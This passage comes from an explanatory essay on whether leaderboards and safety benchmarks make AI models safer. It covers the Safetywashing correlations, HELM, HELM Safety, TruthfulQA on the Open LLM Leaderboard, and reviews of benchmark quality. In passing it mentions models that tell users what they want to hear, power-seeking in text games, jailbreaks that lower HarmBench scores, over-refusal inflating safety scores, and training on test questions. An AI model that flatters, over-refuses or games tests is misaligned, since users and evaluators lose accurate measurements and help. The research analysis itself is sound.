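- the size and type of the developer's organisation, and how many models it had published
- the project's age, activity and popularity
- whether the developer reported the carbon emissions from training, as a sign of general conscientiousness
- how many times the developer had entered the model, and whether anyone had flagged it for improper evaluation.

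The result would be unlikely to arise by chance alone (p = 0.001), but it rests on few cases. Only about 69 of the 789 models documented risks, and the regression has 24 predictors. That is roughly three documented cases per predictor, while a common rule of thumb is at least ten. As a result, some of the other estimates are implausible. The estimate for models that write code would mean their odds of documenting risks were about 16 million times lower, but it is too uncertain to be meaningful. The accuracy estimate is much more stable, but its exact size is not reliable.

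The sample is also unusual because Chakraborti and colleagues kept only those of the leaderboard's 7,173 complete entries that met strict definitions of open source, including public training data. Developers who share their training data may document risks differently from those who don't.

Risk documentation was less common among higher-scoring models, but not among leaderboard models as a whole. Of the 789 leaderboard models, 8.7% had risk documentation, slightly more than the 7.9% in a broader sample of 7,092 open-source models, most of which were not in the leaderboard sample. In that broader sample, developers who reported an evaluation had about 2.5 times the odds of also documenting risks.

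Competition could explain this link if developers chasing a high score spent less time on documentation, but the controls don't account for two other possible explanations. A weaker model has more limitations to describe, and the section of the card that the software checked covers limitations as well as risks. A developer who makes small changes to somebody else's model might also score well and leave the warnings to the original card. Comparing the same developers' cards before and after they joined the leaderboard would better test whether competition changed their behaviour.

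Even a proven effect on documentation would not show an effect on safety methods. Chakraborti and colleagues did not judge whether the risk descriptions were adequate or examine how developers trained the models. A developer can fit a temperature carefully and leave the risk section blank, or copy standard warnings into the card of a model that has no protection.

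## Do leaderboards for safety itself solve the problem?

Ranking models by safety has produced useful information about them, but there is little evidence that it has made released models safer. The idea is that if developers work on whatever a ranking measures, they will work on safety once it is ranked. Researchers have tried this by building separate safety leaderboards, adding safety columns beside accuracy, and including a safety test in a headline average. One difficulty is that a larger model often gets a better safety score without any safety work.

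### The case for safety scores

Advocates of safety benchmarks accept the argument about incentives and want to use it. One is Dan Hendrycks, who helped introduce the softmax baseline for OOD detection. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), which Hendrycks co-wrote, describes a benchmark as an implicit competition that affects where research effort and money go. It quotes the computer scientist David Patterson: "For better or worse, benchmarks shape a field." On this view, a well-designed safety benchmark would draw researchers towards making models safer at a given level of capability, which the paper calls differential safety progress.

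Shared scores would make companies' claims easier to compare. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed et al., 2024) cites a survey that counted 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018. As of March 2024, evaluations of state-of-the-art models had used only 12 of them.

Specialist rankings such as RobustBench and OpenOOD have improved testing, but most standard image models still come without the methods they rank.

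### Separating safety from capability

Ren and colleagues asked whether safety benchmarks measure anything that ordinary benchmarks don't. For their main analysis they used 26 chat models and proceeded as follows:

1. They collected each model's scores on 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense.
2. They rescaled each benchmark to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so that none would dominate just because its scores were more spread out.
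3. They used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of the 12 scores on which the models differed most. A model's value on this combination is its capabilities score.
4. They ranked the models by capabilities score and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the two orders matched.

With only two benchmarks, step 3 is simple. If models that do well on one tend to do well on the other, the combination weights them equally:

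capabilities score = (z₁ + z₂) / √2

z₁ and z₂ are the rescaled scores. A model one standard deviation above average on both benchmarks gets 1.41, while a model one above average on the first and one below on the second gets 0. With all 12 benchmarks, this single number captured 70.8% of the variation among the chat models, so they differed mostly in that some were better at nearly everything.

Step 4 uses Spearman's rank correlation. If no models tie, it is

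ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the gap between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models. Suppose the five most capable models, in order, rank 2nd, 1st, 3rd, 5th and 4th on safety. The squared gaps add up to 4, so ρ is 0.8, or 80%. If the safety order were exactly reversed, ρ would be −100%.

The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, which gives a sense of what counts as high. Ren and colleagues treat anything below 40% as low.

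### Which benchmarks follow capability

These are some of the results for chat models. Ren and colleagues reversed some scores so that a higher one always means safer:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | understanding long passages; used in research on supervising stronger AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
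| MT-Bench | answers that people would prefer | 78.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | answers that visitors vote for | 62.1% |
| Discrim-Eval | bias in decisions, such as approving a loan | 33.2% |
| CrowS-Pairs | stereotypes | 28.5% |
| BBQ (ambiguous questions) | social bias when the text does not settle the answer | −37.3% |
| MACHIAVELLI | power-seeking and harm in text adventure games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | not repeating the answer a user prefers | −66.8% |
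| WMDP (biology) | lacking knowledge that could help make weapons | −87.5% |

Around half of the safety benchmarks in the study correlated strongly with capability. The share would be lower without tests like Chatbot Arena and GPQA, which correlated strongly but may not count as safety benchmarks. The study includes Chatbot Arena because companies treat matching human preferences as a form of alignment, but most people use it as a general ranking. GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions, and its creators hoped it would help people learn to supervise systems that know more than they do.

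The models also ranged widely in ability, from a Qwen model with half a billion parameters to Mixtral 8x22B, which is hundreds of times larger. Such a wide range tends to raise correlations. Today's leading models are much closer in ability, so their safety scores might depend less on capability, as happened with OOD detection among the most accurate image classifiers. No one appears to have repeated the whole analysis on models from 2026.

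### Calibration and resistance to attack

How closely calibration tracked accuracy depended on the metric. The Brier score had a correlation with accuracy of 95.5% across language models and 98.5% across image models, while root mean squared calibration error, a relative of expected calibration error, had correlations of only 20.1% and 15.2%.

The reason is that the Brier score is the sum of two parts, each averaged over the confidence levels c:

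Brier score = average of (accuracy at c − c)² + average of (accuracy at c) × (1 − accuracy at c)

The Brier score is the sum of the squared calibration error and a second term, called refinement, which shrinks as a model approaches perfect accuracy. A model that is right 80% of the time and always assigns 80% confidence has no calibration error, and its Brier score is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. A model that is right 90% of the time and always assigns 99% confidence scores 0.09² + 0.9 × 0.1, or about 0.098. Lower scores are better, so the second model ranks well ahead of the first despite being overconfident.

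Switching an image leaderboard from accuracy to the Brier score would therefore fix little, because the order would hardly change. A team could still gain a place or two by fitting a temperature if its rivals had almost the same accuracy. Ren and colleagues recommend the calibration error instead, but ranking by that alone would encourage teams to use the constant-confidence trick. The Brier score works better for comparing calibration methods on one model, because the model's accuracy then stays fixed.

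Results for resistance to attack also depended on the type of attack. Scores on ANLI and AdvGLUE, the collections of misleading text from the GLUE period, had correlations of 81.5% and 65.5% with capability. The ordinary GLUE questions behind AdvGLUE already had a correlation of 61.7%, so altering them had done little to separate robustness from general ability. Resistance to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get a model to answer a request it should refuse, had correlations between −28% and −43%.

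The same pattern held across 63 adversarially trained image models. Accuracy on ImageNet-A, a set of naturally confusing photographs, had a 97.9% correlation with ordinary ImageNet accuracy, while accuracy under a PGD attack had a −41.8% correlation with it. Ren and colleagues suggest that fixed sets of hard examples are more likely to measure capability than attacks that adapt to the model. Their jailbreak results don't test this cleanly, because the jailbreak prompts were also prepared in advance on other models.

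### Winning by scaling alone

A developer can climb a ranking based on ETHICS or TruthfulQA by training a larger model on more data. Ren and colleagues estimated the computation used for training with a standard approximation:

training computation ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

(A token is a word or part of a word.) Among the chat models, this figure correlated 83.1% with TruthfulQA scores and 81.6% with ETHICS scores. Developers who can afford more computation can also afford more safety training, which might explain part of the link. But TruthfulQA scores also correlated 69.7% with capability among base models, which have only been pre-trained.

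A team might have to choose between a new safety method and a larger model, either of which would add three points to an ETHICS score. The larger model would also do better at mathematics and programming, so the team would have a strong reason to choose it. In the multitask model, giving weight to a safety score that rises with capability mostly increases the reward for capability.

The company can then advertise the gain as progress on safety. This is safetywashing, even if it isn't deliberate. BBQ, for example, contains a second set of questions, included as a comparison, in which the text does state the answer. These questions test little more than reading, and scores on them have a 76.8% correlation with capability. Ren and colleagues report that Google DeepMind nevertheless presented results on them as a safety metric.

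"Safetywashing" concludes that asking people to use a benchmark properly does not work for long. Early research on how well models recognize damaged images used scores that adjusted for a model's general accuracy, but later papers drifted back to scores that didn't. The paper's main remedies are to choose safety benchmarks that correlate weakly with general capabilities and to publish that correlation with every new benchmark. Nobody appears to have counted how many benchmark creators now publish it.

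### Can capability make systems safer?

One reply is that a safety improvement counts however the developer achieved it. If a larger model repeats fewer medical myths, its users benefit even if nobody was working on safety. The by-product gains in OOD detection were of this kind. Ren and colleagues accept that more capable systems should cause fewer accidents.

They answer that other risks grow at the same time. The more capable models in their study knew more that could help someone make a weapon and were more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear. A rise in one safety score therefore doesn't show that the overall risk has fallen. (WMDP measures knowledge, so a model that refuses to share what it knows may be less dangerous than its score suggests.)

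They also conclude that if scaling will improve a property anyway, safety researchers should spend their limited time on problems that larger models will still have. This is sensible advice if the trend continues, but that isn't certain. Researchers who in 2021 counted on scaling to improve calibration would have been disappointed.

### Did anyone use HELM's extra columns?

Another approach is to keep one leaderboard but show several metrics. In *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) tested 30 models on 16 core tasks and reported up to seven metrics for each task: accuracy, calibration, robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency. They covered 98 of the 112 possible task-metric pairs. They wanted to stop the other metrics from being "second-class citizens to accuracy".

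The project, known as HELM, raised the share of core tasks on which the average model had results from 17.9% to 96.0%. The extra columns also added information beyond accuracy. More accurate models were worse calibrated on one test of common sense but better calibrated on a set of science questions. A large model from Microsoft and Nvidia had the third best accuracy on questions about stories, at 72.6%, but its accuracy fell to 38.9% when the team added changes such as typing errors.

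A year later the team launched *HELM Lite* (Liang, Mai and colleagues, 2023), a simpler version without most of these columns. The team said it dropped robustness and fairness because both had closely tracked accuracy, and calibration because outsiders could no longer get probabilities from many newer models. HELM Lite ranks models by mean win rate, the share of comparisons with other models that a model wins on accuracy or a similar metric, averaged over the tasks. The team left safety to a separate benchmark and cited the simplicity of Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard as an inspiration.

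There seem to be no published figures on how many readers looked at the extra columns or whether any developer changed a model because of them. The calibration column is a discouraging case, because companies that cared about their place in it had a reason to keep supplying probabilities, yet many stopped. They may have had commercial reasons that outweighed any ranking. Dropping robustness made sense statistically, but a high average correlation doesn't help someone who picks the one model that fails when users make typing errors.

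The original tests were also expensive, with about $38,000 in fees, and took 19,500 GPU hours. Later HELM rankings have stayed simple, and Stanford CRFM's *HELM Arabic* (2025) compares models by mean score. Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*, the project's software documentation, still lists bias and toxicity among its metrics but now refers users to a "Maintenance Mode Policy".

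### A separate ranking for safety

HELM's safety benchmark appeared in November 2024. Kaiyom and colleagues chose 24 models based on their results on popular capability benchmarks, ran them on five safety tests, and averaged each model's results into one score. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came first.

The result depended on how hard the testers tried to make the models misbehave. For nine models, the team reran one of the five tests, HarmBench, with automatically generated jailbreaks. Scores fell by about 26% on average. Claude 3 Haiku's score fell from 0.913 to 0.625, which moved it from second to fourth among the nine. The main ranking used the HarmBench scores from the version without these jailbreaks.

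Only one of the five tests, XSTest, checks whether a model wrongly refuses harmless requests, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process. A developer could therefore raise a model's scores on three of the other tests by making it refuse more often, and lose points only on XSTest, which makes up a fifth of the average. Kaiyom and colleagues also warn that the top scores were already close to the maximum and that even the best models probably still behave unsafely at times.

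The HELM Safety ranking gives outsiders comparable results without waiting for companies to publish any, but it does not seem to have changed what companies publish. Stanford HAI later found that companies had published few results on shared tests such as BBQ, which HELM Safety includes.

### TruthfulQA inside a headline average

Readers can ignore an extra column or a separate ranking, but not a test that counts towards the main score. TruthfulQA, a test of 817 questions, made up one sixth of the average on the first Open LLM Leaderboard, so a 12-point gain on it raised a model's average by 2 points, as much as the same gain in mathematics would. More than 2 million people visited the leaderboard in ten months, according to Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again*.

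Some high scores had nothing to do with truthfulness. In *I broke TruthQA by accident, should it be counted in the avg?*, Henk717 describes a model trained from scratch on messages from an online chat group. It could barely write a coherent sentence, but on TruthfulQA it beat Meta's LLaMA-65B, a model more than 3,000 times its size. A Hugging Face representative explained that the test's answers were unevenly distributed, so a model that favoured one or two answer labels could do well. The model's poor writing didn't lower its score because the test only compared the probabilities of the listed answers.

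A user named Henk717 asked for an average score that left out TruthfulQA. Hugging Face kept the test, saying it was interesting for models that were already good at other tasks and that nobody should treat it as the main measure. Another user complained, in *Reasoning behind including TruthfulQA?*, that models with high scores were more likely to deny true statements, such as that an actress had appeared in a particular film. The complaint is based on one person's informal tests, but a model could plausibly do well on questions about myths by denying more statements, including true ones.

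In mid-2024, Hugging Face replaced all six tests. It said that some had become too easy and that some newer models showed signs of having trained on test questions. It named TruthfulQA and GSM8K, the school mathematics test, as two that had appeared in fine-tuning data. The six replacements cover knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and following instructions, and none is a safety test. Hugging Face has since archived the leaderboard.

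This is the clearest sign of changed behaviour in any of these cases, but the change was to train models on the test's own questions, which raises the score without making a model more truthful about anything else. Some people may have done so by accident, by reusing a dataset without checking it. The same thing happened with the mathematics test, so the problem isn't limited to safety. Including a safety test in the headline average, as advocates of open rubrics also want to do for abstention, therefore requires questions that developers cannot see in advance.

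### How good are safety benchmarks?

Even a ranking that developers take seriously will only help if the test is sound. Three studies from 2026 found widespread problems.

In *Benchmark of Benchmarks*, Chu, Shen and colleagues (2026) examined all 31 benchmarks they could find on jailbreaks, prompt injection and hallucination from the two years after ChatGPT's release. Two researchers spent more than 220 hours trying to run the code. About 12 of the 31 worked as supplied, another nine worked after repairs, and the rest either didn't run or offered no code. The code did not improve over the two years. Only 6% of the benchmarks came with guidance on ethical use, although some contained harmful material.

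When people repair a benchmark in different ways, their results may no longer be comparable. Chu and colleagues also found that benchmarks with working code received more citations per day than those with no available code. Citations per day had a correlation of 0.71 with the standing of the best-known author, measured by a citation index, but no significant correlation with how well the code was written. This doesn't prove that reputation decides which benchmarks catch on, because famous authors may produce better ideas and citations are a poor measure of use.

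In a larger review, *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) asked whether the tests measure safety at all. They classified 210 benchmarks and found that 170 (81%) tested only for risks that people already understood, using prepared prompts or templates. Only five dealt with problems that are well known elsewhere in machine learning but rarely treated as safety issues, among which the team counts OOD detection. Most benchmarks (166, or 79%) relied mainly or entirely on a pass rate.

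A pass rate doesn't measure how serious each failure is. If one model fails 2 of 100 prompts by telling an offensive joke and another fails 2 by explaining how to make a poison, both score 98%. A pass rate also doesn't measure how often the situation arises. Suppose a model gives in to 5% of dangerous requests. That means 50 failures per million messages on a service where one message in 1,000 is such a request, but only five where one in 10,000 is. Yu and colleagues recommend combining benchmark results with estimates of how often such situations arise, and grading harm by severity. Only 36 of the 210 benchmarks distinguished levels of severity, and 14 of those included a principled reason for the levels.

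Many safety tests are also too small to rank models reliably. Tim Beyer and colleagues note in *Position: LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2026) that common ones contain only 100 to 500 harmful prompts. If an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 prompts, the true rate could plausibly be from 42% to 58%. On a leaderboard where adjacent scores differ by a point or less, many of the rankings would be due to chance. Haupt and colleagues' formula would give such a noisy score less weight.

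All three teams offer guidelines or a checklist. It is too early to tell whether benchmark creators will follow them.

### Plural evaluation and protected venues

Some researchers doubt that better safety scores are the right goal. Sobhan Lotfi and colleagues argue in *Position: There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See* (2026) that benchmarks worked for capability because people could agree on the right answers, such as whether a photograph shows a bird. People do not yet agree on what makes a system safe or aligned, so a safety leaderboard could lead the field to settle on whichever definition caught on first.

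They propose that conferences judge papers in several ways. One panel might reward benchmark results and another new ideas, and the conference would accept the best papers from each instead of merging the criteria into one ranking. It could choose partly by lot among papers of nearly equal merit. They also want venues and funding for research whose goals are still unsettled. They cite a partial example, the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), which judges papers on correctness and significance and doesn't require a benchmark gain.

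Nobody can count the ideas that benchmark culture has suppressed. Lotfi and colleagues concede this and compare their case to conservation, where people protect species without knowing which will turn out to matter. But their historical examples are ideas that survived. The 2014 paper that introduced generative adversarial networks, a method for producing realistic images, did not claim to beat existing methods, and one reviewer thought it might be too weak. The conference accepted it anyway, so the ordinary system can also accept such work.

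They give no evidence that TMLR has changed what researchers study. One way to look for it would be to compare the same researchers' papers in TMLR and at ICML, counting how many in each group report calibration or accept lower accuracy for the sake of safety. A difference would suggest that the venue affects what people publish, though researchers may just send their less competitive results to TMLR.

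Protected venues also address only part of the problem. Specialists already study calibration, OOD detection and adversarial training, and a new journal for them would not give a company any more reason to release its model with a fitted temperature.
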